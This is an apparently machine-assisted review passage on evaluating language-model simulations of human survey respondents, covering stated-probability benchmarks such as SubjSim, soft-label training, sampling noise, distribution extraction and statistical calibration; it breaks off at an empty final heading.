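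Few people will answer the same question 100 times carefully. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), people rated the same photographs several times. The variance of their ratings was stable from the second rating to the fourth but rose significantly in the fifth, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Spreading the questions over weeks, as in the kidney study, should reduce fatigue and people's memory of their earlier answers, but it also gives them more time to change their minds.

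People may also vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, repeated some questions several times in a row and told participants in advance. A large majority still gave different answers. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people make the same choice twenty times at once, and most of those who mixed their answers did so consciously. Someone who decides to pick A in 14 of 20 repetitions isn't making 20 independent draws, and that proportion may poorly predict what they would say if asked once.

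The other obstacle is that repeated human answers are expensive to collect. For this reason, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, keep a single human answer as the target, even though they query their language model several times per question to capture the spread of its answers.

### SubjSim's probability balls

For their benchmark, SubjSim, Wang and colleagues asked people to state their probabilities. They decided against asking the same question repeatedly because repetition can tire people, change what they remember and make them reflect.

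Wang and colleagues recruited 193 annotators, who first answered 30 background questions on matters such as employment and whether they were an only child. Each annotator's answers became their persona. Each annotator then answered 100 opinion questions, giving 19,300 person-question pairs. The questions came from seven survey programmes, including the American Trends Panel, the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The researchers used a language model to translate the foreign questions into Chinese, then adapted the wording by hand. One question asks whether companies, individuals or public institutions should protect personal information online.

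For each question, the annotator divided a fixed number of balls among the options and could not continue until every ball was placed. The annotator received 10 balls for two options, 12 for three or four, 15 for five and 20 for more than five. The share of balls on an option is the annotator's stated probability for that option. The graduate student, with 12 balls, might put six on salary, four on stability and two on interest, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

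Asking a person to divide ten balls among the possible answers measures their whole distribution in one sitting, but only in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone who would answer yes 97% of the time has to put either nine or all ten balls on yes.

Psychologists have tried similar shortcuts. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* points out that two people may choose the same point on a rating scale even if their behaviour varies to different degrees. Kloft, Snijder and Heck (2024), in *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses*, therefore let people mark a lower and an upper bound, which takes less effort than measuring them repeatedly.

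### Do people know how variable they are?

Stated probabilities are useful only if people can judge their own variability. Anvari, Rensing and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, compared how changeable people thought they were with how much their ratings changed. About 400 people filled in questionnaires about their changeability. Over the next seven days they rated their feelings up to five times a day, their personality up to twice a day and their self-esteem once a day. The correlations between perceived and measured variability ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, so one measure accounted for at most 9% of the variance in the other.

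This is indirect evidence about SubjSim, because the questionnaires asked about changeability in general and moods respond to events. Someone who misjudges how much their mood varies might still know that they are torn between salary and stability.

Two studies compare the distributions people state with their repeated answers to the same questions. In one, *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), 67 people rated each of five film and television trailers five times, from one to five stars. They also stated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how confident they were that each number of stars was appropriate. The researchers turned these confidence scores into a distribution. In 207 of 211 comparisons, it did not differ significantly from the distribution of the person's repeated ratings.

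That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because five ratings can reveal only very large differences. Jasberg and Sizov's method also works only when a person's repeated ratings vary, which probably explains why they report 211 comparisons and not 335 (67 people times five trailers). If so, they left out the cases where someone gave a trailer the same rating every time, and a spread-out stated distribution would have been most clearly wrong in those cases.

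In the repeated ratings, most people varied little and a few varied a lot, while in the stated distributions most people had a similar spread of about 1.3 stars. Jasberg and Sizov suggest that the stated version is closer to what people really think, but the response format could explain much of the result. Even someone certain that a trailer deserved four stars had to give every other rating a confidence of at least 1, so their stated distribution would have a spread of about 1.2 stars.

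*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison. In one experiment, 103 students in Zurich chose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs. Each pair appeared four times, mixed in with the others. Afterwards, the students saw each pair again and chose an urn of four balls, one of which would be drawn at random to decide which lottery they got. The urns ranged from four balls for one lottery to four for the other, with every mix in between, so students could exactly match how often they had chosen each lottery earlier.

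In the 945 cases where students chose a mixed urn, the mix matched the proportions of their earlier choices only 15% of the time. Some mismatch is inevitable because four choices are a small sample, but about 41% would have matched if each urn had shown the student's true choice probabilities and the four choices had been independent. The urns were also more evenly mixed than the choices had been. In 61% of the cases, the student had picked the same lottery all four times, compared with about 25% expected if the urns had been accurate.

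The urns were much better at showing who varied more. Students who had been less consistent chose more evenly mixed urns, with a correlation of 0.78. This is far above the correlations Anvari and colleagues found, perhaps because the urns concerned the very choices the students had just made. If SubjSim's annotators behave the same way, their balls will rank people and questions fairly well by variability but overstate how much the answers vary.

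However, the urn a person chooses may not match how they would behave. A student who would pick the safer lottery three times in four may still want it for certain when choosing an urn. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) lists three explanations that economists give for chosen mixtures: people like mixing, they choose with some random error, or they are unsure what they prefer. Fewer than 15% of the observations in Adeney's experiment were consistent with a liking for mixing.

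SubjSim's ball allocations can also be read in more than one way. The graduate student might put six of the 12 balls on salary because salary is half of what matters in a job, and still answer "salary" every time. Wang and colleagues do not report asking any annotators to answer the questions repeatedly or place the balls a second time, so nobody knows how well the allocations predict answers or how stable they are.

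### Why training on one answer pushes a model towards certainty

Ordinary datasets contain neither repeated answers nor stated probabilities. Developers usually train simulations on them by supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the log loss on the recorded answers. If the student said "salary", the loss is 0.69 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. In this one example, any probability the model leaves on "stability" increases the loss.

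Wang and colleagues prove that such training ends in certainty, but their proof assumes full capacity, meaning that the model can set its probabilities for each training example without affecting those for any other. An LLM's probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1, so training can only approach certainty.

Real models also share their weights across examples. If a model can't tell two students apart, its best prediction is the mix of their answers. How close fine-tuning comes to the certainty in the proof therefore depends on how easily the model can tell people apart and how long it is trained.

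Two conditions in SubjSim favoured memorisation. Its training set covered 165 annotators, few of whom are likely to have given the same 30 background answers, and standard fine-tuning went through the data five times.

### How SALT pools similar people

As an alternative, Wang and colleagues propose subjectivity-adaptive soft-label training (SALT), which replaces each person's single answer with a soft label built from the single answers that similar people gave to the same question.

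SALT first groups the training data by question, because answers are comparable only when people had the same options. A separate model then turns each persona and question into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar descriptions close together. Since everyone in a group answered the same question, the distances mostly reflect differences between personas. SALT counts the answers within a radius of each person, including the person's own. If 12 people within the student's radius said salary, eight said stability and five said interest, their shares of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20 become the soft label. The developer trains the model to bring its probabilities close to this label, as measured by KL divergence.

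The radius matters because it trades one error for another. A small radius includes few people, so the label is noisy. A large one brings in people who are less like the student. Wang and colleagues show that, apart from constant factors and any failure of the model to learn the labels, the total variation distance between the model and the person is at most

L·r + √(K_eff / (n·r^d)).

Here r is the radius, n is the number of people who answered the question, and d is the number of dimensions along which personas differ (estimated at 28 for SubjSim). L is how quickly response distributions change with the distance between personas. The first term is the error from including dissimilar people. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of neighbours, roughly n·r^d, grows.

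K_eff is the effective number of answers a person gives,

K_eff = (Σₖ √pₖ)².

It is 1 for someone who always gives the same answer and K for someone equally likely to give any of K answers. For the graduate student it is 2.9. A person who spreads their answers over more options needs more neighbours for an equally reliable estimate, so the best radius grows with K_eff:

r* ∝ (K_eff / (n·L²))^(1/(d+2)).

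Since nobody knows a person's true K_eff, SALT estimates it from the model's current predictions and updates the soft labels every 30 training steps. It replaces L with a constant chosen by trial and error.

With 28 dimensions the exponent is 1/30, so the student's radius is only about 4% larger than that of someone who never varies. But volume grows so fast in that many dimensions that, under the theory's assumptions, it would contain about 2.7 times as many neighbours. Wang and colleagues argue that errors in K_eff hardly matter because they hardly change the radius. By the same arithmetic, an estimate twice the true value widens the radius by only 2% but nearly doubles the number of neighbours.

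The paper also describes SALT as falling back to single-label training when a person's answers hardly vary, but the formula does not ensure this. The radius for someone who never varies is only slightly smaller than the student's, and SALT still mixes in the answers of anyone within that radius.

Any pooling depends on similar people having similar response distributions. If Ana and Ben have the same persona, their soft label is an even split, which fits neither of them. Pooling can also create preferences that nobody holds. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) warns that pooled choices can look irrational for this kind of reason.

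### What pooling achieved

Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways and tested it on the 28 annotators they had held back. The table gives the average distance between the model's probabilities and the way the annotators distributed their balls.

| Training method | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.575 | 4.280 |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.550 | 6.882 |
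| Distribution shift alignment | 0.494 | 3.390 |
| Standard fine-tuning on single answers | 0.395 | 1.287 |
| Pooling everyone who answered the question | 0.307 | 0.388 |
| Pooling within the same radius for everyone | 0.284 | 0.315 |
| SALT | 0.272 | 0.288 |

SALT did best, but most of its advantage over standard fine-tuning came from pooling everyone's answers to a question and giving each person the same soft label. This alone achieved 72% of SALT's reduction in total variation distance and 90% of its reduction in KL divergence. Restricting the pool to similar people added most of the rest, and adapting the radius to each person added about a tenth of SALT's reduction in total variation distance.

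The KL divergence fell so sharply because it heavily penalises a model for giving a tiny probability to an answer the person considers likely, which a model that has learned to be certain often does. Preference optimisation produced a worse KL divergence than no training at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method treating every option except the recorded answer as wrong, including options the person might well have chosen.

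They also divided the questions into thirds by subjectivity coefficient, calculated from the balls. In the middle and top thirds, SALT beat standard fine-tuning on all four of the study's measures, and in the top third it cut the KL divergence by 96.9%. In the bottom third, SALT did better on KL divergence and maximum mean discrepancy (another measure of distance), but standard fine-tuning did better on total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. When people have a clear favourite, their own answer is already a good label, and adding other people's answers blurs it.

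Wang and colleagues report that SALT's improvements over every other method are statistically significant. Their significance test resamples the 2,800 test cases as if they were independent, but the cases come from only 28 people answering the same 100 questions. The real uncertainty is probably larger than reported, which matters most for small differences such as the one between SALT and a fixed radius. The evaluation covers new people but no new questions, so it doesn't show how well the trained models would predict answers to new questions.

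### Top answers in place of random draws

SALT's theory treats each recorded answer as a random draw from the person's distribution of answers. SubjSim instead uses the annotators' top options as training labels and breaks ties by taking the option listed first.

Suppose 25 neighbours all share the graduate student's probabilities. If each gave a randomly drawn answer, about 12 or 13 would say salary, seven or eight stability and five interest, and the soft label would roughly match those probabilities. But salary is the top option for all 25, so under SubjSim's rule the soft label puts all its probability on salary. Pooling would push the model towards certainty, just as single-label training does.

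SALT's soft labels in SubjSim therefore reflect how top answers differ between similar people, as a substitute for how much each person's answers vary. The results suggest that this worked reasonably well for these annotators, but almost any method that makes the model less certain might have helped. Wang and colleagues do not report a score for giving every option equal probability, which would have been a simple check. The benchmark also favours less certain models if people spread the balls more widely than they would spread their answers, as the lottery experiment suggests they might.

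Drawing each training answer at random from the annotator's distribution of balls would have fitted the theory and been closer to an ordinary survey. It would also have made the labels noisier, which would probably have hurt standard fine-tuning more than pooling.

The choice of annotators may have helped pooling as well. Wang and colleagues recruited them through a university's online forum, and most were young and university-educated. They accept that the group doesn't represent the wider population but consider this less important for a benchmark about individuals. The annotators' similar backgrounds could still affect the comparison between methods, because such people may have more similar response distributions. In a national sample, pooling everyone's answers would mix people who differ more, and finding the right neighbours might matter more.

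SubjSim contains both a distribution and a single answer for each person and question, so Wang and colleagues could also have used it to check whether match accuracy misranks real models. Their results include no accuracy scores and therefore don't show that it does.

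## What limits distributional scoring in practice

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution, whether they come from one person or a group. So even a model with exactly the right probabilities for graduate students would differ somewhat from the distribution of answers given by any 20 of them.

### Sampling error and the human floor

If people are equally likely to choose any of four options, the proportions in a sample of 20 answers will differ from the true probabilities by an average total variation distance of about 0.15. With 100 answers, the average distance falls to about 0.07.

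These figures come from the ordinary spread of a sample. If people choose an option with probability p, the share of n people who choose it has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average size of the deviation is about 0.8 times that, because the distribution is roughly bell-shaped. Total variation distance is half the sum of the deviations, so

expected distance ≈ 0.4 × Σₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n).

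For four equally likely options, the expected distance is 0.69/√n. Halving it takes four times as many people, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4,800. Wang and colleagues prove that with K options the expected distance is at most ½√(K/n), whatever the probabilities are. For four options, this limit is 0.22 with 20 people and 0.10 with 100. These are cautious figures for planning a study before anyone knows how the answers will split.

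A measured distance must therefore be compared with the score a perfect model would get. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* estimates that score by splitting a survey's respondents into two random halves. It scores each simulation against samples from one half, then scores equally large samples from the other half in the same way, and calls this second result the human floor. On its measure of error in the correlations between answers, the floor for one survey was 1.10. Simulated people built from demographic facts scored 1.65, so roughly two-thirds of that score could have come from sampling alone.

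The right floor depends on how the simulation produces its answers. Two samples of people both contain noise, so the distance between them is about √2 times the distance between one sample and the truth. With four equally likely options and 100 people in each sample, the distance between the two samples is 0.10. This floor is fair for a simulation that draws one answer per simulated person, as that study's did. But a model that outputs probabilities directly adds no sampling noise, and a perfect one would score 0.07 against a human sample, so one that scores 0.10 has reached the human floor but still has errors to correct.

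For the same reason, a model can agree with a sample of people better than another sample does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its respondents into random halves and compared how the halves ranked the questions on several measures. For ideology, the two halves' rankings correlated at only 0.35, while a fine-tuned model's ranking correlated with that of a half at 0.47. An error-free prediction would have reached about √0.35, or 0.59.

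Ignoring sampling noise can create false findings. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) asked eight models to distribute 1,000 hypothetical Americans with given features among the answers to Pew survey questions. The models at first seemed worst at unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists. But few such people had taken the surveys, so the human distributions were noisy. The paper attributed 0.099 of the 0.277 error for Republican atheists to sampling noise, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical profiles.

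Subtracting the error a perfect model would get from sampling noise overcorrects. Suppose half of all people say yes and a model predicts 60%, so its true error is 0.10. Measured against samples of 100 people, its average error is still about 0.10, while a perfect model's is about 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 leaves only 0.06, which understates the true error. The overcorrection is larger for small groups, so it makes a model look better on unusual people, who tend to be in those groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that these distances don't subtract exactly. They also ran a more convincing check, keeping only groups of at least 100 people, and found that errors were not significantly larger for unusual profiles than for typical ones.

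Squared distance avoids this difficulty, because its expected value is an exact sum:

Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n.

The squared distance between a model's prediction and a sample of human answers equals, on average, the model's squared error plus sampling noise, which the researcher can estimate from the answers themselves. Suppose a group splits 50–30–20 and a model predicts 60–30–10. The model's squared error is 0.02, and with 20 people the expected noise is 0.031, which is larger. Subtracting the estimated noise requires no extra interviews, but it can produce a negative estimate on a single question, so it is useful only as an average over many questions. The result also can't be converted back into total variation distance.

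The other remedy is to ask more people, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. One wave of the Pew panel contains about thirty Black Republicans, enough to estimate a four-option distribution to within about 0.13 on average. Defining a group more narrowly, to bring it closer to a single person, makes the target noisier. Noise also makes groups look more different from one another than they are, so a model that reproduced the true differences would appear to understate them. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), noise accounted for about a fifth of the variance between societies' average answers.

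### Reading a distribution from a model

A researcher can get a model's answer distribution by reading the probabilities it gives to the options' tokens, sampling its answers many times, or asking it to state percentages. These methods can give quite different distributions for the same model and question.

Token probabilities are often unavailable. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-5.5 rejects requests for them and that Anthropic's interface does not provide them. Many other providers return only the most probable tokens, and Ahnert and colleagues point out that some answer options may therefore receive no probability.

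Repeated sampling works with any model but reintroduces sampling error, now in the estimate of the model's distribution. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) builds that estimate from five sampled answers. If the model gave four options equal probability, an estimate from five answers would typically be about 0.3 away from the model's actual distribution. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a variant in which the model writes 30 answers in a single reply, as a string of digits. Those answers are not independent draws, because each digit depends on the ones before it.

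Stated percentages usually come closer to people's answers than sampled answers do. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages also came closer than token probabilities for every instruction-trained model tested. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) explains why, with results from three open models on the World Values Survey. The human answers had an average entropy of 0.77. Stated percentages were slightly more spread out, at 0.83 to 0.87, while token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

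However, the two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of questions. A model can therefore state a realistic distribution for a country but, when asked to answer as someone from that country, usually pick an option it had rated as less likely. A spread-out guess can also score well by luck. When one model stated percentages without being told which country to imitate, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

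Liu and colleagues propose averaging the two distributions, with weights chosen so that the answer with the highest token probability remains the most likely. Across six models and three surveys, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. Averaging changes the reported distribution but not the answers the model generates, so a researcher should still score whichever distribution the synthetic answers will come from.

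The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly a model samples. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives salary, stability and interest probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Its distance from the graduate student's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.30 at a temperature of 1, 0.09 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. A developer who tries several temperatures and reports the best result has fitted the model to the test, so the final score should come from questions that weren't used to choose the temperature.

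A model's stated probabilities can also be unstable, which is a separate problem from inaccuracy. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. The most likely destinations settled after a few repetitions, but the unlikely ones kept changing. For flights from Indianapolis, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model named 19 airports in its first reply and a total of 32 over 20 replies. For an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the count rose from 29 to 100.

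Changing the traveller's description or the circumstances of the trip moved the distributions by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.13 to 0.33, while switching between sizes of Llama moved them by 0.36 to 0.50. Each model gave fairly consistent results when the researchers reworded the prompt or shuffled the list of airports. But the models disagreed so much that most of them must have been wrong about travellers, and the study had no human answers to show which.

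Instability matters less when a researcher averages over many questions. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated one set of GPT-4o-mini simulations four times, the distributions for the same group and question differed between runs by 0.119 on average. For groups defined by one feature, that is more than the 0.079 difference between random halves of the real people. But the model's average error over all questions changed by less than 0.001 between runs.

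A researcher who wants to report on one question or one group therefore has to repeat the query. Five runs of each combination of four wordings and four option orders already take 80 queries per question. Averaging the replies also changes the simulation, because the average may be closer to people's answers than any single reply a user would receive.

### Right totals, wrong people

Suppose a researcher has everyone's correct answers and shuffles them among the respondents. The totals don't change, so any comparison of group distributions still gives a perfect score, even though every person may now have the wrong answer. In this example, four people answer two questions, one on raising taxes and one on expanding public health care.

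| | Real answers | Whole records swapped | Only health care answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | yes, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| Finn | yes, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| Gus | no, no | yes, yes | no, yes |
| Hana | no, no | yes, yes | no, yes |
| *"Yes" answers to each question* | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| *Correct answers* | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| *People who answer both alike* | 4 | 4 | 0 |

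Swapping whole records gets every person wrong but keeps the link between support for higher taxes and support for public health care. Swapping only the health care answers reverses that link, even though half the answers are still right. A campaign that used this second simulation would conclude that supporters of higher taxes oppose public health care.

When one answer is very common, shuffling the simulated answers among people still leaves many of them correct. If 80 of 100 people say yes, at least 60 will have the right answer under any shuffle, and about 68 will under a random one. A simulation can therefore match the totals exactly and get most individual answers right without any information about who holds which view.

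Real simulations make errors of this kind. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* gave three models the demographic profiles of respondents to three American surveys. The simulated people's answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated answers as in the real ones. After the researchers adjusted the simulated answers on one survey so that the overall distribution for each question matched the human one, the correlations for the two open models were still about 1.5 and 2.4 times as strong as in the human data.

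A score based on correlations can mislead too. Random answers weaken every correlation, so a simulation whose answers are too strongly correlated can score better by becoming less consistent. The demographic simulation with an error of 1.65 had only about half of people's test–retest reliability. When the researchers sharpened its probabilities until it was nearly as consistent as people, its error rose to 2.54. They therefore compared methods at equal reliability, where their own method, which gives each simulated person lasting departures from the party line, had an error of 1.65 and the best alternative had 2.15. Both were well above the human floor of 1.10.

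*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models on a Lithuanian survey in which 263 employees answered 68 questions about work. The overall score combined six properties, including correlations between answers and differences between groups. The best model scored 0.81, while a Gaussian copula scored 0.82. A Gaussian copula is a statistical method that reproduces each question's distribution and the correlations between questions, without using a language model. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

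The copula had an advantage because it learned from other employees' answers to the same questionnaire. But a researcher who already has such answers would gain little on this score from the language model. The simulated data could also lead to false conclusions. They showed significant indirect effects, in which one attitude affects work performance through another, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

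To detect errors about individuals, a researcher needs real answers from the people being simulated. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) correlates real and simulated answers across participants for each question, and separately compares the spread of the two sets of answers. In the four-person example, swapping the records gives a correlation of −1, although the spread is exactly right.

Checking how answers to different questions are related also takes more data. Ten questions with four options each have over a million possible combinations of answers, far too many to estimate from a survey. Researchers therefore compare pairs of questions, which misses relationships that involve three or more. The Lithuanian survey's 68 questions form 2,278 pairs, and with 263 people a typical correlation is uncertain by about 0.06.

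### Behaviour without a fixed list of answers

If the graduate student can describe what matters in a job in their own words, they will probably never write the same paragraph twice, and no two students will write the same one. The total variation distance between two samples of paragraphs would then be 1 even if both samples came from people, so it couldn't distinguish a good simulation from a bad one.

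Researchers can sort open answers into categories or convert them into ratings, then compare the distributions. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that such methods reduce open answers to single numbers. A category such as "salary" hides the difference between "I need the money for my mother's care" and "I want to retire at 40". The score also depends on which categories are used and on who or what sorts the answers.

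Another approach is to ask judges whether they can distinguish simulated texts from real ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies that treat judges' failure to do so as evidence of validity. But a text that somebody could believably have written can still misrepresent the person or group being simulated. In one study the paper cites, models wrote about what it is like to have a particular identity, and the results tended to resemble outsiders' descriptions of the group more closely than members' own. A judge from outside the group could easily miss this error.

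Sequences of actions raise a related problem. Ten choices, each with five options, can produce almost ten million sequences, and the situation at each step depends on the earlier choices, so even someone who repeats the whole task will rarely reach the same situation twice. Researchers can score each next choice instead, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur, but that score can miss errors that build up when the model acts on its own.

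Small errors of this kind can accumulate into large ones. If a model's probabilities are within 0.02 of a person's at every step, the distance between their distributions over 20-step sequences can be as much as 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 0.33. This limit holds only if the model is equally accurate after every possible history, including those that no person in the data produced.

When simulated people interact, each responds to what the others do. If a simulated seller makes an offer that no human seller made, the data contain no human reply to compare with the simulated buyer's. Wang and colleagues leave sequential, multi-agent and open-ended settings to future work.

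The usual remedy is to run the simulation from start to finish and compare its outcomes with those of human groups, such as how often negotiators reach a deal and at what price. As with Centaur's average reward, a match in outcomes is limited evidence about the behaviour that produced them. Human data also become more expensive, because 100 people negotiating in groups of five provide only 20 independent outcomes.

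### Estimating effects with human data

Even a simulation that closely resembles people can give the wrong answer to a research question. Suppose a model predicts donations correctly on average, but predicts $1 too much for Democrats and $1 too little for Republicans. If Democrats actually give $2 more than Republicans, the model's estimate of the difference will be $4. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate biased by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

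Hullman and colleagues conclude that resemblance to human answers on earlier tasks can't guarantee a valid estimate on a new one. Researchers would have to know that the model had not trained on the study's materials and that its errors did not change the average or difference they wanted to estimate. Hullman and colleagues argue that anyone who knew that much about the human answers would no longer need the simulation.

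*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, for example, simulated an experiment on how news stories affect support for government spending. With one open model, the demographic simulation reproduced the pattern of effects well, with a correlation of 0.85, but exaggerated their size. Stories shifted real people's views on the topic they covered by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but shifted simulated people's views by 0.64. The improved method reduced the simulated shift only to between 0.39 and 0.48. A campaign could have used the simulation to pick its most persuasive story, but would have greatly overestimated the story's effect.

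Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses answers from real people to correct the model's errors. In one version, prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for a larger group).

Suppose 52% of 200 people support a policy, while the model predicts 60% for those 200 and 63% for 10,000 others. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 63) = 55%. The formula corrects for the model's eight-point overestimate among the 200 but keeps its prediction that support is three points higher among the others.

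The estimate is valid even if the model is badly biased, because the bias affects both of the model's averages equally and cancels out. This requires both groups to come from the same population, or weights that make them comparable. The model must not have been trained on the data, and the human sample must be large enough to measure the model's errors. If λ is 0, the formula ignores the model, so with a well-chosen λ the estimate should be at least as precise as one from the human answers alone.

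So far the gains have been small. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two large surveys, the gains were up to 14%.

When estimating a simple average, adding unlimited simulated answers multiplies the effective sample size by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers. A 13% gain corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35, and doubling the effective sample size would take a correlation of 0.71.

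People's inconsistency also limits the gain. When Park and colleagues repeated their economic games after two weeks, participants' choices correlated with their earlier ones at 0.44 on average. If that figure measures reliability, a model that perfectly predicted everyone's steady tendencies would still increase the effective sample size by less than 80%.

Generating more simulated answers narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the simulation's error. If a simulation puts support at 60% when the truth is 55%, a 95% confidence interval based on 100 simulated answers runs from about 50% to 70% and includes the truth. With 10,000 answers, it runs from 59% to 61% and excludes it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, Huang, Wu and Wang use real survey data to choose how many simulated answers to count, so that the intervals are wide enough to contain the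 truth at the intended rate on average. Their method counts fewer answers when the simulation is worse.

Calibration corrects population-level quantities such as averages and effects. It doesn't make any simulated person more faithful, and it needs new human answers for each population and question. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who have collected enough human answers to measure the model's errors may find those answers sufficient on their own. They see uncalibrated simulations as more suitable for exploratory work, such as finding confusing questions or choosing which experiments to run with people. They warn that even there, small biases can produce many false leads, because the effects social scientists look for are often small.

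## Where accuracy and distributional measures agree and where they diverge

In theory, a simulation's match accuracy can rise even as it becomes less like the people it represents. Whether this changes conclusions in practice depends on which simulations a researcher compares. Park and colleagues provide a good test because they scored the same simulations on individual answers and on eight distortions that earlier researchers had found in simulated samples.

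### Eight distortions

Three of the measures apply to one question at a time. Mean bias is the gap between the average simulated answer and the average human answer, in standard deviations of the human answers. Variance compression is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, so a ratio below 1 means the simulated people differ too little from one another. Distributional distance is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers, in steps along the answer scale.

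Another three measures describe how answers to different questions are related. They are the average strength of the correlation between answers to pairs of questions, the share of total variation that lies along a single dimension (such as left to right), and the average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology.

The remaining two measures come from the experiments and games. Effect inflation is the size of a treatment effect among simulated people divided by its size among real people, taking the median of five experiments. Hyper-rationality is how much closer the simulated players' average choice is to the most profitable choice than the real players' average is, as a fraction of the amount at stake.

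| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Spread of answers relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Distributional distance | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Share of variance on one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
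| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| *Match accuracy* | *60.4%* | *72.8%* | *75.2%* | *79.5%* |

Park and colleagues calculate how much each richer simulation closes the gap between the demographic simulation and the participants. For example, raising the spread from 0.70 to 0.87 closes 57% of the gap. Across the eight measures, the combined persona closed a median of 53.5% and the fine-tuned model 69.3%.

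The fine-tuned model's score of 1.0 for experimental effects is less impressive than it looks, because it is a median. In one experiment the model showed no effect where participants showed a clear one, and in another it showed twice the human effect. A model fine-tuned on demographic facts alone erased most of the effects, which gave it a median ratio of 0.0. By the same calculation it still closed 86% of the gap, because 0 is much closer to 1 than 8.2 is.

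### Why accuracy and distribution improved together

On questions with ordered options, accuracy and distributional distance rank the simulations identically. From worst to best, they are the short self-description, demographic facts, survey answers, the interview, the combined persona and the fine-tuned model. Across that order, accuracy rises from 59.7% to 75.2% and distance falls from 0.39 to 0.12.

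Accuracy and distributional measures agree when accuracy is high, partly because the error rate limits how far apart the simulated and human answer distributions can be. If a simulation gives the wrong answer for 27% of people, the total variation distance between the two distributions can't be more than 0.27. As accuracy approaches 100%, that distance must approach zero. At 60% or 70% accuracy, the limit is 0.4 or 0.3, so the simulated distribution can match the human one closely or differ from it substantially.

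When rerun, the combined simulation repeated 95% of its survey answers, almost as many as the interview-based one. If a simulation always repeats its answers, its expected match accuracy is 1 minus its average distance from people's response distributions. Among such simulations, the more accurate one is therefore closer to those distributions.

By the same calculation, the combined simulation is at a distance of about 0.27 from the average participant's response distribution. Some of that distance arises because the simulation never varies its answers. The limits calculated earlier from the retest imply that even a simulation that always gave each person's usual answer would be 0.11 to 0.21 away.

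### More accurate but less varied

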